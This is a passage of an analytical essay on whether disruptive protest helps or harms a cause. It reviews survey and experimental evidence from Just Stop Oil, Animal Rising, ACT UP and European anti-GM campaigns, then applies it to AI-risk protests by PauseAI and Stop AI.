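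COP27, a United Nations climate summit, took place at the same time and could have caused these rises. Social Change Lab therefore checked whether support rose most among the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen most, and found that it did. But even if greater awareness caused the greater support, the effect was small. Awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points on its scale, and each extra point went with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, which accounts for roughly a third of the average rise in support. The blockade may not have caused even that part of the rise, because someone who started following climate news that week might have both learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that such people should also have become keener on climate policies, but they did not.

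The survey's policy questions were a fair test of whether people turned against Just Stop Oil's demand. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* lists questions on new oil exploration, new oil and gas licences, and home insulation, and the first two were close to that demand. Support for these policies rose overall, which Social Change Lab credits to the summit. It rose slightly less among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

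There were also signs of polarization. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who identified with it weakly. This pattern was clear in people's overall answers, but much weaker when Social Change Lab looked at how each person had changed between the surveys (*p* = 0.14, not statistically significant). The pattern in the overall answers may only mean that people who follow the news have firmer opinions on both sides.

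### What an invented protest can show

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions that researchers write or adapt. Vignettes are good for isolating a single cause. Joly and colleagues, for example, could move the same protesters from a park to a street and change almost nothing else, which is impossible with a real protest.

The biggest weakness of these experiments is that every participant has to read about the protest. Ozden, who worked on the M25 study, argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that this removes the main advantage of disruption, which is that many more people hear about it. In his view, a radical protest may do less good each time someone sees it and still do more good in total. For example, a march that reaches 1,000 people and persuades 5% of them gains 50 supporters, while a blockade that reaches 10,000 and persuades 1% gains 100.

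But the argument works only if each viewing increases support for the cause, and a study that compares a blockade with a rally can't show whether it does. Studies that compare people who read about a protest with people who didn't are more relevant, but their results conflict. The trial of 100 articles found that policy support rose, while Vandeweerdt's earlier experiment found that support for the demand fell.

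Vignettes also tend to explain what the protesters want, which real coverage often doesn't. Few people in Berglund and colleagues' survey could describe Just Stop Oil's demand, so most people who disliked the group had no clear demand to turn against. An experiment that spells out the demand may exaggerate the backlash against the cause. It may also present the protesters more favorably than the *Daily Mail* does, which used the word "eco-zealots" in almost a third of its articles about the group.

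Reading about a blockade is also much less annoying than being stuck in one. People usually answer the questions within minutes of reading, so their answers can't show whether the dislike lasts. Researchers have tried to measure that after real protests, including one at the Grand National horse race. The British researchers suggest that the effect of one article might build up with the effects of others, or fade before it can.

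### Familiar and unfamiliar causes

None of these experiments varied how familiar the issue was, and none tested a protest about AI. The nearest substitute is to compare studies by how much their participants probably knew about the issue beforehand.

| Study | Already familiar | Demand or policies | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Causes such as abortion | Support for the cause fell in 5 of 6 experiments | — |
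| *Extreme Protest Tactics* (France) | Climate change | Support fell | — |
| Joly and colleagues | Climate change and Last Generation | No clear change | — |
| Mannoni | Climate change and protests at artworks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nylund and colleagues | Climate change | — | Concern rose |
| Vandeweerdt (two articles) | Climate change, but probably not every demand | Support fell | Importance rose, concern unchanged |
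| Vandeweerdt (100 articles) | Climate change and often Just Stop Oil | Support for related policies rose | Importance rose, concern unchanged |

These findings give some support to the first-impression view. Concern about climate change, on which people have years of information, hardly ever fell, but opinion fell on Danish motorway plans, which people had probably thought about much less. Where both the issue and the protesters were very familiar, as in Germany and Italy, one more report changed almost nothing.

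Nylund's idea that a well-known issue is more resilient is still a guess, because other explanations fit just as well. Annoyed readers may have turned against the motorway demand because it was the activists' own, regardless of how familiar it was. Familiarity also didn't protect the causes in Feinberg and colleagues' experiments, or climate policy in France.

But some evidence hints that people unfamiliar with a cause might react less strongly to its protesters. Dasch and colleagues found that people who sympathised with a cause reacted more strongly to its protesters' tactics, and Schürmann's left-leaning participants lost the most sympathy. The moderates gained in the university catering dispute, which is probably the closest of these cases to an obscure cause. Few participants can have known much about the dispute beforehand, though everyone had at least heard of sustainable food.

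Feinberg's team suggested that a little-known movement might consider extreme action at first and become more moderate later. This suggestion agrees with the attention view, but their experiments did not test it.

The M25 study doesn't fill this gap either. The share of respondents who said they had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87% before the blockade to 92% afterwards. That increase was only about 70 people, too few to show much about how people respond to a group they have just heard of, and all of them had presumably heard of climate change already.

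A direct test would need both people who have never heard of AI risk and people who know it well. In each group, researchers could show some people a report of a blockade and others an interview with a scientist, then ask everyone about a pause on AI development. They would struggle to learn what newcomers think without any introduction to the issue, because the questionnaire would itself introduce it, probably in a less confrontational way than a blockade.

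## How long a first impression of a cause lasts

Most experiments on backlash measured opinions within minutes, so they can't show whether a blockade makes a passer-by less receptive to concerns about AI risk for an evening or for ten years. People who expect lasting harm rely on the primacy effect, and the best-known evidence for it comes from experiments that used lists of adjectives describing a person.

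### Asch's word lists

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, the psychologist Asch (1946) read college students a list of words describing a person and asked them to write a short sketch of that person. One group of 34 heard the first list below, and another group of 24 heard the second.

- intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious
- envious, stubborn, critical, impulsive, industrious, intelligent

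Both groups heard the same words, but most of the first group described an able person with some faults, while most of the second described someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. Asch thought that listeners formed an impression from the first words and interpreted the later ones to fit it. One student in the first group supposed that the man was stubborn because he knew what he was talking about.

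If a first impression of a cause affects how people interpret what they hear later, someone who already thinks of AI risk as a subject for cranks may take a worried professor's certainty as a sign that the professor is a crank too.

Asch also found that later words could overturn a first impression. In another experiment, he put "evasive" at the end of a mostly flattering list. Some students ignored it because it didn't fit, but one wrote that it "changed my entire idea of the person". He also told 52 students that the first three words on his original list described one man and the last three another, then said they were the same man. Most found the two halves hard to reconcile, but 33 said they had dropped their earlier impressions and formed a new one.

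Later research supports the basic effect but suggests that it is often small. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* lists three attempts to repeat Asch's work, only one of which clearly tested word order. That study, Sullivan's *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (2019), compared descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious" with the same words in reverse order and found a small advantage for whatever came first. *Matters Order* (2019), however, reports a strong primacy effect in three experiments with nearly 900 people, using indirect tests meant to capture gut reactions.

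When people judge real behaviour, the effect can disappear. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) found that people's overall impressions of someone depended more on what they saw in later situations than in earlier ones. Judging behaviour is probably closer to everyday life than judging a list of adjectives. But according to the study, early information may still affect how people behave towards someone, and so whether they learn any more. For example, a passer-by who starts avoiding leaflets about AI will learn little that could change his first impression.

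### When the latest message wins

Whether the first or second of two messages has more influence depends on the timing. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had people read the two sides of a court case. When people read the sides a week apart and gave their opinion right after the second, the second side had the advantage because they had partly forgotten the first. Psychologists call this a recency effect. When people read the sides back to back and gave their opinion a week later, the first side did better.

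In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how long first impressions of political issues last. In one experiment, participants read that the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, helped to prevent terrorism, that it threatened civil liberties, or both. When people read both arguments in one sitting, the arguments tended to cancel out. When they read them days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the one they had read last.

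First impressions lasted longer among people who thought carefully about what they read. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman asked some participants to judge how each statement affected their support for the law, and others only to pay attention to the statement's language. Those who judged each statement's effect formed firmer opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

This is mostly good news for protesters, because a passer-by who glances at a sign and walks on is likely to form only a weak opinion, which a scientist on the news a month later should be able to change. But someone who argues about the blockade over dinner may keep the opinion he reaches there. The people who take the issue most seriously when they first hear of it would then be the hardest to win back, and a new cause needs them most.

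In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, Druckman and Thomas Leeper (2012) asked whether earlier exposure to similar messages, which they called pretreatment, makes the results of experiments on political messages misleading. They gave people a message in an early session and tested their response to another one later. The later message had little effect on people who had formed strong opinions the first time, but it still worked on people with weaker opinions, for whom the early message had worn off.

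Pretreatment may explain why one more report of a blockade hardly changed Germans' opinion of climate activists. It also means an experiment on a familiar cause could easily underestimate the effect of a first encounter with an unfamiliar one.

All these participants read what the researchers gave them. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let some people choose their own information about health care policy over time, and the recency effect vanished. These people kept the opinion they had formed from the first message and rejected later messages, much as people did when the researchers repeated the first message several times.

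That is the best experimental support for the first-impression view, although Americans had been arguing about the issue for years. The finding applies to the passer-by only if he looks for information about AI risk and picks articles that confirm what he thought of the protesters. If he isn't interested enough to look, his impression may fade.

### Forgetting the messenger

People who hold the attention view can hope that a bad first impression will not only fade but give way to the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. A passer-by might forget who told him about AI risk but remember what they said.

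A message can become more persuasive with time. Researchers first noticed this during the Second World War, when they showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The film's effect on opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Later experiments suggest that this happens because people stop connecting the message with its untrustworthy source, even though they can still name the source.

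The sleeper effect was hard to reproduce, and by 1973 two reviewers thought researchers should give up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets and found a real but very small average effect. Among people who had a reason to distrust a message, persuasion rose over time by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. The typical study had only 27 such people, far too few to detect a change that small, so it's not surprising that many studies failed to find one. Albarracín (2017) later described the effect as reliable under certain circumstances.

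A blockade is poorly suited to producing this effect. The effect is stronger when the arguments make a strong impression from the start, but a blockade offers only a few words on a sign. It is also stronger when people are willing and able to think about the message, and a passer-by who is late for work has little time to do so. Most importantly, it is stronger when people hear the argument before they learn why they should distrust it. In 17 experiments by Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues, the effect mostly appeared only in that order, whereas people at a blockade see the protesters first.

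One result in Kumkale and Albarracín's data is even more discouraging for an unknown cause. Among the studies that gave the reason for distrust last, they classed only one, from 1971, as covering an issue that participants knew little about. In that study, persuasion *fell* over time by about one standard deviation. The estimate is very uncertain, but this study is the closest of them to the passer-by's situation.

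The same process can also hurt a cause. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on false news stories, found that the warnings helped only briefly before people's political bias returned. If a newspaper wrongly calls protesters violent and then prints a correction, readers may remember the accusation longer than the correction.

Kumkale and Albarracín also distinguish the sleeper effect from a simpler pattern, in which a message turns people against what it recommends and they later drift back to their original view. The backlash wears off, but nobody has been persuaded. The best long-term study of a disruptive protest seems to have found this pattern.

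### The 2023 Grand National protest

On 15 April 2023, Animal Rising activists got onto the racecourse at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse racing event, and delayed the start. The next day, in a Guardian article, *Why did we protest at the Grand National* (2023), they said they wanted to "finally make Britain talk about our treatment of animals".

People in Britain talked about the protest for a while. Rogers, Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab counted over 400 articles published in a single day that mentioned the group, and its members received more than 60 interview invitations. A journalist had leaked the plan some days earlier, so new volunteers were signing up before the race. Donations rose sharply afterwards.

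The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample just before and just after the protest. The more people had heard about Animal Rising or its protest, the more they said they had thought about animal welfare or rights in the past week. But people who had heard more became less likely to agree that society has a broken relationship with animals, or that it needs to change how it treats animals used for entertainment and food. Their opinion of vegans got worse too. Animal Rising had asked the researchers to measure some of these attitudes because it hoped to improve them.

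The harm was limited to people who already viewed the cause unfavourably. Attitudes improved among the much smaller number who viewed it very favourably. Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports the researchers' suggestion that people choose news outlets that match their politics, and that this hardens their views. People who had heard about the protest from *The Guardian*, social media or friends supported Animal Rising more than those who had heard about it from the BBC, while those who had heard about it from ITV supported it less.

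Social Change Lab surveyed people again six months later. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, which gives a sample of 1,356, reports that knowing about the protest was no longer strongly linked to worse attitudes to animals, even among people who had reacted most negatively at first. However, people were also thinking about animal welfare no more often than before the protest.

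Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. They compared separate samples of the public and found that attitudes to animals had improved overall during the six months, so they suggest that the backlash might be a necessary setback on the way to progress. But The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* reports that attitudes improved whether or not people knew about the protest, which is a reason to look for another cause. Social Change Lab concedes in its announcement, *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*, that unrelated factors could explain the improvement, though it finds it intuitive that the protest contributed.

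The evidence of short-term harm is correlational, like that from the M25 survey, because nobody decided at random who would hear about the protest. Suppose a racing fan who reads everything about the Grand National hears a lot about Animal Rising and, in the same week, hears jockeys and trainers defending their sport. His attitude to animal campaigners gets worse, and the survey links this to his awareness of the protest, but the jockeys and trainers may have persuaded him. Or he may have been getting more irritated with vegans all spring and clicked on stories about the protest for that reason. Surveying the same people twice removes the effect of stable differences between them, such as having always liked racing, but not of changes like these.

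Social Change Lab also ran an experiment in which 4,757 people read short descriptions of various protests, including activists taking sheep from farms and blockading fast-food drive-throughs. Disruptive protests worsened attitudes there too, so the Grand National protest is more likely to have caused at least some of the harm. The recovery has no similar experimental support, and a weak link might also have lasted six months without the survey detecting it.

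The Grand National protest is only a partial test of the first-impression view, because people already knew the subject even if they hadn't heard of Animal Rising. Everyone in Britain had eaten meat or decided not to, and most people had some opinion about horse racing. When their anger at the protest faded, they could return to their earlier views. The passer-by has no earlier opinion of AI risk. When his irritation fades, he may be left with a neutral memory that some people worry about AI, a faint sense that the subject is silly, or nothing at all. The Grand National study can't show which is most likely.

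### What would keep a bad impression alive

Most impressions from a single message fade, so a lasting one probably needs something to renew it, and repetition is the most obvious candidate. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. *The Trajectory of Truth* found that this effect shrank with time but was still present when people saw the statement again a month later. Long delays are not well studied. Of about 360 results in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, only 41 came from tests more than a week after people first saw the statement.

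The attention from the Grand National protest had gone within six months, so a group that wants to stay in the news has to keep protesting. But a bad impression that would have faded after one blockade may last if a passer-by reads about a new one every few weeks, particularly if the newspaper uses the same insulting word for the protesters each time. A single protest is therefore safer than the first-impression view suggests, but also less useful than the attention view suggests.

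Competing information should weaken a bad first impression. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that a credible scientist who appears a month after the blockade has a good chance of countering that impression in most people. The cause is in more danger if only protesters ever speak for it in public. But a scientist can help only if people hear her, and Druckman, Fein and Leeper found that people who choose their own information may keep their first opinion.

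An early label might last longest, because it affects how people interpret the rival information. Asch found that some words affect interpretation much more than others. When he described a man as intelligent, skillful, industrious, determined, practical and cautious, and added either "warm" or "cold", that one word changed whether students thought he was generous, happy or good-humoured. Swapping "polite" for "blunt" made much less difference. "Warm" also had less influence in a list with "vain", "shrewd" and "unscrupulous", where most students took the man's warmth to be insincere.

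By analogy, "disruptive" may be a fairly harmless label for a cause, since it describes what some people did one morning. "Crackpot" is worse because it gives passers-by a reason to discount whatever they hear next. The HPV vaccine's association with one side of a political fight probably had the same effect. But a label lasts only if people keep using it, and parents kept encountering that association because state legislatures kept debating the vaccine. Protesters also don't fully control the label, since passers-by may already have one for AI risk from films.

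## Two historical cases: AIDS and genetically modified crops

Most surveys and experiments follow people's reactions to a protest for a few months at most. Two campaigns lasted years, long enough to show whether a group that many people disliked could still get what it wanted. ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) campaigned for AIDS drugs in the United States, and activists in Europe campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops. The GM campaign is probably the closer match for AI risk.

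### What Americans thought of AIDS before ACT UP

ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987, too late to introduce many people to AIDS. *The Polls-A Report* (Singer, Rogers and Corcoran, 1987) collected earlier surveys in which the share of Americans who had heard of the disease rose from 77% in June 1983 to 99% in August 1986. Only 6% knew anyone who had it, so most people got their idea of AIDS from the news.

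How important people considered AIDS depended on the question they were asked. In December 1985, when the *Los Angeles Times* asked people to choose the country's most important problems from a list, 8% chose AIDS, fewer than chose any other problem. But *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991) reports that 31% saw it as the country's most important health problem in late 1985, 33% in late 1986 and 70% in April 1987.

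Rogers and colleagues trace that last jump in coverage, in 1987, to news other than ACT UP's protests. In February, a federal health official had recommended testing everyone who went into hospital or applied for a marriage licence, which started a row about privacy. ACT UP held its first protest in March, so a careless event study would wrongly attribute the jump to the group. According to ACT UP NY, the group's own website, its first major media coverage came in March 1988, when AIDS had been at the top of the list for about a year.

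Protest didn't cause the earlier rise in coverage either. Six major newspapers and broadcasters together ran about 14 stories a month on AIDS until July 1985, when the film star Rock Hudson disclosed that he had it. Soon afterwards, an Indiana school refused to admit Ryan White, a 13-year-old with AIDS. From then on, the six outlets averaged 143 stories a month in total. More than 10,000 Americans had been diagnosed by then, but journalists had mostly treated AIDS as a disease of gay men and drug users and given it little space.

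Many Americans also blamed the patients. Gallup's *Fear and Anxiety During the 1980s AIDS Crisis* reports that in 1987, 51% thought people with AIDS were at fault for getting it, and 21% wanted to isolate them from society. More than two in five thought the disease might be God's punishment for immoral sexual behaviour. Yet 78% thought people with AIDS deserved compassion, and about two-thirds said in early 1987 that the government was spending too little on it.

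ACT UP therefore faced neglect and stigma more than ignorance. The little-known part of its cause was how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, tested and approved medicines. Probably few people without a serious illness had an opinion about that.

### From Wall Street to St Patrick's Cathedral

On 24 March 1987, about 250 people joined an ACT UP protest on Wall Street. According to PBS, they sat down in rush-hour traffic and hung an effigy of the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young. They were angry that AZT, the only licensed AIDS drug, would cost $10,000 a year. Their flyer, described in the NYC LGBT Historic Sites Project's *ACT UP Demonstration at the New York Stock Exchange*, also demanded faster release of new drugs, public education and an end to discrimination. Police arrested 17 people. Soon afterwards, the FDA announced that it would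 cut two years from its approval process. POZ's *All in Good Time* says that the CBS newsreader Dan Rather credited ACT UP with the change.

He was probably too generous. That spring the government also made it easier for patients to take experimental drugs outside trials, a proposal that had stalled since 1983, according to The Scientist's *FDA Issues Final Rules on Fast Track Drugs*. Officials admitted that calls to help people with AIDS had revived it, but many of those calls predated ACT UP. The Los Angeles Times (1989) argued that activists had at most accelerated an existing trend, since the average drug approval time had fallen from 7.8 to 4.2 years under Young, who took office in 1984. The Reagan administration also wanted to regulate drug companies less.

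The protest at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland on 11 October 1988 was larger and much better prepared. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the turnout at about 1,500. The protesters wanted patients to have access to drugs as soon as early trials showed they were safe. They also wanted to end trials that gave some dying patients a placebo, and to open trials to women, drug users and people of colour. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo."

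*Good Activist, Bad Activist*, a London Review of Books review of Sarah Schulman's history of ACT UP, describes how the group's media team sent out hundreds of press kits, telephoned reporters to explain the issues and introduced local journalists to protesters from their own states. This could move a story from the inside pages of a Texas newspaper to the front. Just Stop Oil's name got much more coverage than its demand, and this sort of work might have helped.

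Nine days after the protest, the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reported new rules for life-threatening diseases. Pink Sheet's *FDA accelerated approval reg requires replication of Phase II findings* (1988) says the FDA expected the rules to shorten clinical testing by a third to a half. It also mentions earlier drafts, so officials had presumably been working on the rules for some time. The protest more clearly improved ACT UP's access to the FDA, which began returning the group's calls promptly.

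A smaller action more plausibly had a direct result. In September 1989, activists dressed as traders got into the New York Stock Exchange, chained themselves to a banister and unrolled a banner telling people to sell shares in AZT's manufacturer. Three days later, the company cut the drug's price by 20%. But a trial had shown a month earlier that AZT also helped infected people without symptoms. This gave the company many more potential customers, which may have made a lower price easier to accept.

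ACT UP's most famous protest was against the Catholic Church's opposition to abortion, condom distribution and sex education, and had little to do with AIDS drugs. On 10 December 1989, thousands of people gathered at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York. Activists had agreed to interrupt only the sermon, but one stood on a pew and shouted, and another crushed a communion wafer. Police arrested 111 people. Gay in the 80s' *1989 ACT UP disrupt mass at St Patrick's Cathedral New York* (2019) says that the mayor and even some members of ACT UP condemned the action.

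ACT UP Oral History Project's *Stop the Church* calls the protest the group's most notorious demonstration and the first to bring it worldwide attention. A Schneps Media review of Schulman's book notes that the protest, unlike other actions, had no specific policy goal. According to GLAAD, Schulman considers it a greater success than anyone could have predicted. As evidence, one activist points out that two weeks later a television reporter asked the cardinal how he could open hospices for people with AIDS while opposing condoms. But an ACT UP member who trained police officers kept hearing complaints about what the group had done in "our church". These are anecdotes, and both could easily be true.

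### Attention, opinion and drug access

Public concern about AIDS fell during ACT UP's most active years. If drug access had depended on that concern, it should have improved most when concern was highest. Gallup (1997) found that 68% of Americans named AIDS as the most urgent health problem in 1987, 45% in May 1991 and 29% in 1997. The share naming health care costs rose from 1% in 1987 to 30% in 1992, so concern about costs had partly displaced concern about AIDS.

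Over the same decade, the share who blamed people with AIDS for catching it fell from 51% to 40%, and the share who wanted to isolate them fell from 21% to 7%. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Moving Politics* credits the movement with winning sympathetic attention for the disease and for gay people in general. The movement may have helped, but so may health education and, by 1997, much better drugs. Still, the polls make it hard to argue that ACT UP caused lasting public hostility to people with AIDS.

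The anger over the cathedral protest also did not stop officials from working with ACT UP. In June 1989, Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed the group's proposal for a "parallel track", which would give promising drugs to patients who could not join a trial. The government published the final policy in April 1992, more than two years after the protest. But *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval* reports that companies submitted only one drug under the policy, and that it reached about 12,000 patients.

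### The treatment experts and the street protesters

The parallel track came from a committee of ACT UP members, few of them scientists, who had taught themselves how drug trials work. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't know, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for the group. Iris Long, a chemist with no previous ties to gay activism, taught newcomers.

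These experts and their allies could tell researchers how patients behaved in drug trials. Patients who could get a drug only by joining a trial were cheating to get in, sharing pills, and dropping out if they learned they were on a placebo. Researchers who wanted reliable data therefore had a selfish reason to let other patients take the drug outside the trial. Martin Delaney, who ran a patients' organisation in San Francisco, made this argument to doctors in 1988, with Fauci in the audience.

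At a conference in Montreal in June 1989, Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, went to get ACT UP's plan for reforming research. The men who had it wore muscle shirts and earrings, and she was almost afraid to approach them. She read the plan anyway, found parts of it sensible and later invited activists to join her working group. Her first impression did the activists little harm, but she knew enough to judge the plan for herself, while a passer-by would have only their appearance to go on.

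The street protests may have persuaded officials to meet the experts. David Barr of ACT UP recalled that a meeting at the FDA two weeks after the 1988 protest went differently because activists had shown their strength outside and then arrived well prepared. They raised about five issues rather than their full list of demands. ACT UP partly solved the problem Lipsky described, that the anger that gets a leader on television also keeps him out of meetings with officials. It could send different people to protests and meetings, or the same people could behave differently at each.

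Expertise also changed the activists' demands. Many came to accept placebos in some short trials, and by the mid-1990s some wanted the FDA to be stricter. "We were naive," one told Time in *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, ACT UP veterans say they soon realised that access to drugs would not save them without rigorous evidence that the drugs worked.

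Writers on ACT UP disagree about where its strength came from. Histories centred on the treatment experts stress their credibility with scientists, while Deborah Gould, who belonged to the Chicago group, stresses emotion. According to *Moving Politics*, Lambda Literary's review of her book, she traces the turn to militancy to a 1986 Supreme Court ruling that upheld laws against sodomy. In *Life during wartime*, Gould (2002) argues that activists turned shame about homosexuality into shame at the government's negligence, and that this helped keep people involved.

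Schulman gives more credit to a broad coalition, especially to women who had learned to organise in the fight for reproductive rights. She rejects the story of a few heroic white men. In a survey of 413 New York members, 80% were men and 78% were white, but these figures don't contradict her, since a minority may have supplied much of the skill. She also defends the cathedral protest, which has little place in an account that stresses credibility with scientists.

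The people involved also disagree about how much activism achieved. David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, seemed to suggest at an anniversary event that the drugs would have come in due time. Peter Staley of ACT UP told POZ that Kessler was writing activists out of the story. Both men have reputations at stake, but the parallel track, which officials did not design, is a good example in support of Staley's view.

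### GM crops in Europe

Europeans knew much less about genetic modification in the 1990s than Americans knew about AIDS. In the mid-1980s most people did not know what genetic modification was. In the European Union's 1996 Eurobarometer survey, only about a third of respondents correctly rejected the claim that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. The figure was about the same in 1999.

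Opposition rose between those two years from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Many more Europeans had taken a side, although they had not learned much more about genes.

The protests were mostly small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company. Others undressed at the World Food Summit, blocked ships carrying GM crops or destroyed crops in the fields, often in secret. Larger organisations such as Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to stop selling GM food, without breaking off relations with the activists who destroyed crops.

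The protesters' best-known label for GM food, "Frankenfood", came from a 1992 letter to *The New York Times* by Paul Lewis, an American professor of English. Campaigners and British newspapers later made the idea famous. People could understand it without knowing any genetics, and it made the food, rather than the protesters, sound frightening. The tone of the coverage probably did more than the amount of it to turn readers against GM crops.

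Policy also changed. In 1997, several governments banned GM products that the EU had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and most big European chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five governments, including those of France and Greece, refused to approve any new GM crops, which stopped approvals across the EU for several years. In 2018, European farmers still grew hardly any GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million hectares of them.

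Mad cow disease, or BSE, is a serious alternative to protest as the explanation for European opposition to genetically modified crops. In March 1996, after years of assurances that British beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it gave Europeans a good reason to distrust officials who called a new food safe. The news in February 1997 that scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, added to the unease.

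BSE can't easily explain the whole rise. Eurobarometer asked its 1996 questions in the autumn, months after the announcement, so the first figures should already have reflected the immediate shock. Opposition also rose more in Greece, which had not yet had a known case of BSE, than in Britain, which had by far the most. And people who distrusted food regulators could have turned against pesticides or food additives instead. BSE probably made people receptive, and campaigners probably directed their suspicion at GM crops, but nobody can say how far opposition would have risen with only BSE or only the campaigns.

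The campaigners had political advantages too. Green parties sat in several national governments, and the EU's rules let a few countries block approvals for the whole bloc. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists made them more expensive to guard, but companies also had little reason to test crops they couldn't get approved.

### How far the comparison with AI risk goes

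| | AIDS drugs | GM crops in Europe | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awareness at the start** | Almost universal for AIDS, probably low for drug approval | Low at first, with poor understanding later | Wide for AI, much lower for the case that it could cause a catastrophe |
| **Who was harmed** | People already dying, including some of the protesters | No clear victims, but fears for health and wildlife | Nobody so far, but potentially everyone |
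| **Demands** | Specific changes to trials, approval and prices | No GM food in shops or fields | Usually a pause or halt in advanced AI development |
| **Other causes of change** | Celebrity cases, deregulation | BSE, Green parties, national vetoes | Expert warnings, new AI products |

ACT UP offers some support for the attention view, since officials dealt with the group even though much of the public disliked it. But it is weak evidence about first impressions, because Americans had formed theirs of AIDS years earlier. Preparation may be the lesson that best applies to other causes. For example, a group that blocks an AI company's door could bring a demand the company can meet, such as a particular safety test, and people who can discuss that test with engineers.

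The analogy is weaker on bargaining power. Researchers could not run trials without patients, who could refuse to take part, whereas AI companies don't need protesters, though they do need their staff. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a military drone project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. AIDS activists also shared a goal with drug companies and with conservatives who disliked regulation, since all of them wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster. Campaigners who want to slow AI down are asking an industry to give up something valuable, so they can expect it to fight back.

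The GM campaign shows that small, strange protests about a poorly understood technology don't have to ruin a cause, even if the technology has caused no disaster. Frightening ideas about a technology can spread faster than knowledge of it. This should worry AI campaigners who want careful regulation, because answers to the tomato question suggest that people can become firmly opposed to something they still misunderstand.

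GM food was also unusually easy to give up. A supermarket could replace one soya ingredient with another, and its customers would hardly notice. People who use AI would notice if it disappeared, although a pause on new models would let them keep the ones they have. France could also keep GM crops out of its fields whatever American farmers did, but a country that paused AI development on its own would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by a system built elsewhere.

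## What attention AI safety protests have received

Small groups began protesting about AI risk in the spring of 2023, and a rally in London drew about 1,000 people in November 2026. In between, activists padlocked a company's door, held hunger strikes that lasted weeks, and marched from one AI company to the next. These protests now allow a rough comparison of the attention each tactic brought.

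### The first protests and blockades

PauseAI counts a protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May 2023 as its first public action. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) called on governments, particularly the EU, to hold a summit on AI risks and pause development until they were prepared. A blogger reposted one press report as *Rag tag group* (2023). The reporter called the protesters a "small but devoted group" but also explained their fear that AI could end humankind. The timing probably helped them, because Google's chief executive was in Brussels that week to meet legislators and OpenAI's was touring Europe.

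Part of the demand was met six months later, when Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, but nothing suggests that the Brussels protest caused it. PauseAI protested at the summit too. The group's website lists 15 protests up to February 2024, two of them unofficial, in cities from New York to Melbourne. In May 2024, PauseAI coordinated protests in 13 countries before another summit, in Seoul. The list gives no crowd sizes, but *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that about 60 people joined a later protest, against Google DeepMind in June 2025. The protesters accused the company of releasing a new model without keeping its promises on risk assessment.

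Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence, according to the San Francisco radio station KALW (2025). In September and October 2024, its members chose to break the law by blocking a road outside one OpenAI office and twice blocking the entrance to another. In its notice of the trial that followed, Stop AI said its founders would argue that they had to act because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

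The best-documented protest is a blockade on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday, so the blockade probably kept few people from work. FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, apparently about the same protest, reports three arrests and mentions the group's fear of human extinction.

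One of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former college professor, went on trial in 2026. The jury convicted her on four charges, one of which the judge dismissed, and she was sentenced to two weeks in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The blockade led to the AI researcher Stuart Russell testifying for the defence, though his audience was mainly the jury. Gazetteer SF describes media attention to Stop AI as "scattered" and says the group struggled to gain traction in the city. About 20 people came to the group's press conference on the sentence, where Kaufmyn said it was shifting its focus from AI companies to City Hall.

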